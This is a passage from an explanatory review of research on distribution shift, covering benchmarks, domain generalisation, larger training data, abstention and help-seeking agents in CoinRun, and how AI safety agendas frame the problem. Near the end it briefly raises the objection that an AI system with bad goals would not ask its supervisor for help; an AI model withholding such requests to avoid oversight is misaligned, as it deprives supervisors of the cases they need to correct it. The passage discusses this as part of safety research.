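Ready-made benchmarks are probably another reason. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* calls high-quality benchmarks essential for measuring progress on shift and says that tabular ones are lacking. Benchmarks may also influence which problems researchers choose. This is an inference, but the review by Drenkow and colleagues offers some support. In that review, 25 studies concentrated on sensor faults such as noise and blur, and 9 on environmental conditions such as lighting and rain. Most studies generated their corruptions artificially, and noise is especially easy to add to an existing image.

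Ease of publication is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Researchers can publish by improving the score on a standard test or by breaking someone else's defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". This is consistent with papers being easy to produce, but it also shows that correct results are hard to get. Acceptance rates by topic would be better evidence.

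### Training on several domains

Much of the research on general shift has other names. One is domain generalisation, which trains a model on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or image styles, in the hope that it will work in a new domain.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of problem distributionally robust optimisation is meant for. An American online retailer wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, having never before offered more than 20% off. When it built a model in September 2013, it did not yet have a full year of data on anyone who had joined after the offer, so it trained the model on customers who first bought between January and September 2012.

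The model did much worse on later customers, who were a different mix of people. One important relation had also reversed. Before the offer, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, and afterwards they were less likely to. The offer was three items for the price of one, a 67% discount. This was much larger than earlier discounts, so no reweighting of the old customers could have shown how people respond to it. Duan and colleagues recommend domain generalisation and DRO for problems like this, together with tests on simulated shifts, but the tests would cover this case only if someone thought to simulate a much larger discount.

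Tests of domain generalisation methods have been discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them on DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets with several domains each. When they tuned all methods with equal care, none did clearly better on average than ERM trained on the combined training data. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without data from the new domain. The comparison is now old, but in their tests on tabular data, Liu and colleagues also found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. ERM's accuracy can still fall a great deal in a new domain even if no other method does better there, so neither result shows that ERM is robust.

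### Larger and more varied data

Another approach is to train on much more data, so that fewer situations are new. For natural shifts in photographs, this has worked better than changing the training algorithm. More varied data can also help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a study of face classification in which networks with the same architecture did better overall, and more consistently across racial groups, when trained on racially balanced data.

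Plaut doubts that data alone can solve the problem, because the world changes and no training set covers every situation. His example is a robot that learns to make coffee on an empty worktop. If a vase is later in the way, nothing in the robot's training data indicates whether breaking it is good, bad or irrelevant. Adding vases to the data would fix this case but leave other unforeseen situations uncovered.

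Large training sets also make robustness harder to measure. The NLP review found that a growing share of studies assume a shift between training and test data without checking for one. It suggests the main cause is the use of huge text collections, many of them not public. If a language model does well on a supposedly new task, researchers often cannot tell whether it has generalised or saw similar examples in training.

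### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Allowing a system to abstain when it is unsure also changes what worst-case guarantee is possible, even when the ambiguity set includes the label-reversed copy that reduces every classifier to guessing. Suppose a classifier can refer patients to a doctor, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0.1 for each referral. Referring every patient gives an average loss of 0.1 under any distribution. That system would be useless, so the practical question is whether the classifier can refer only the patients it would get wrong.

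Plaut argues that shift is inevitable, so a system should learn to detect it and then ask for help or do something safe. He and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to go right.

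They then let the agent hand over to a mentor, who played the rest of the level, and compared rules for when the agent should ask. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance at every step. Several more elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

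The random rule works because an agent that has missed the coin plays for longer. With a 1% chance per step, it asks for help in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 99% of those that last 500. A late request is only useful here because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request might come too late. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best, and suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

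Conditional shift is even harder to detect from the inputs alone. A detector might flag images from a new scanner, but when an income model is moved from California to Puerto Rico, the new records can look just like its training data even though the correct predictions are different.

### How two AI safety agendas divide the problem

Research agendas in AI safety cover both attacks and general shift, but treat them as separate topics. For example, *Learning Theory*, an agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts generalisation and worst-case robustness under separate headings.

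The main question in generalisation is which of the many functions that fit the training data a network will learn, since these can behave differently on new inputs. AISI complains that most explanations of failures on unfamiliar data are devised afterwards and could not have predicted them. The concern in worst-case robustness is that good average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force a model into a rare, unsafe state.

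The agenda also covers shift under a third heading, scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Continuing to train a system on the situations it meets in use can reduce the shift, but the resulting guarantees cover only average performance, so a single serious error could still occur. The agenda therefore includes the questions of whether similar methods could check an action before the system takes it, and whether a system could decline risky questions without depriving its supervisors of the examples they most need to see.

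Plaut instead treats a new hospital, a jailbreak and a move from supervised to unsupervised work as forms of distribution shift, and divides the research into detecting shift and responding to it. This avoids having to specify in advance what will change, but when the system asks for help, it relies on a supervisor for the right answer, and the supervisor may be slow or have too many systems to look after. Another objection is that an AI system with bad goals would not ask for help. Plaut replies that asking should be part of training, and that the system should be kept uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask. He does not offer the method as a way to catch a system that already has bad goals.

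### Did convenience choose the problems?

The best defence of working on simple cases is that people can often turn a harder problem into one of them. The NLP review gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. For a model given only the phrase, moving from software reviews to cosmetics reviews is a conditional shift. If the model is also given the type of product, the shift becomes a covariate shift, or disappears if both types were in the training data. Adding command of English to the census records did much the same for Puerto Rico. Namkoong, who criticises DRO, still considers it useful where a short description fits the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups.

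Critics reply that real shifts rarely occur alone. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different types usually occur together. For instance, if two hospitals have different rules for admitting patients to a study, the patients' characteristics, the frequency of the disease and the relation between the characteristics and the disease may all differ. A method that corrects for only one of these changes can then give wrong results because of the others.

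Drenkow and colleagues object to the focus on adversarial examples. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, easily exceeds the usual limits on adversarial changes, so a defence designed for changes within those limits offers no guarantee against it. In 11 of the studies they reviewed, noise reduced accuracy by more than 20% even with a method meant to prevent this. They want researchers to understand performance on natural data before concentrating on attacks.

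This criticism is more convincing for adversarial examples than for label shift. Estimates of label shares have proved useful even where the label-shift assumption holds only roughly, while robustness to tiny pixel changes has done little for accuracy on new photographs. Norm balls were a sensible place to start, but it is harder to justify studying them so much more than ordinary noise, blur and bad weather.
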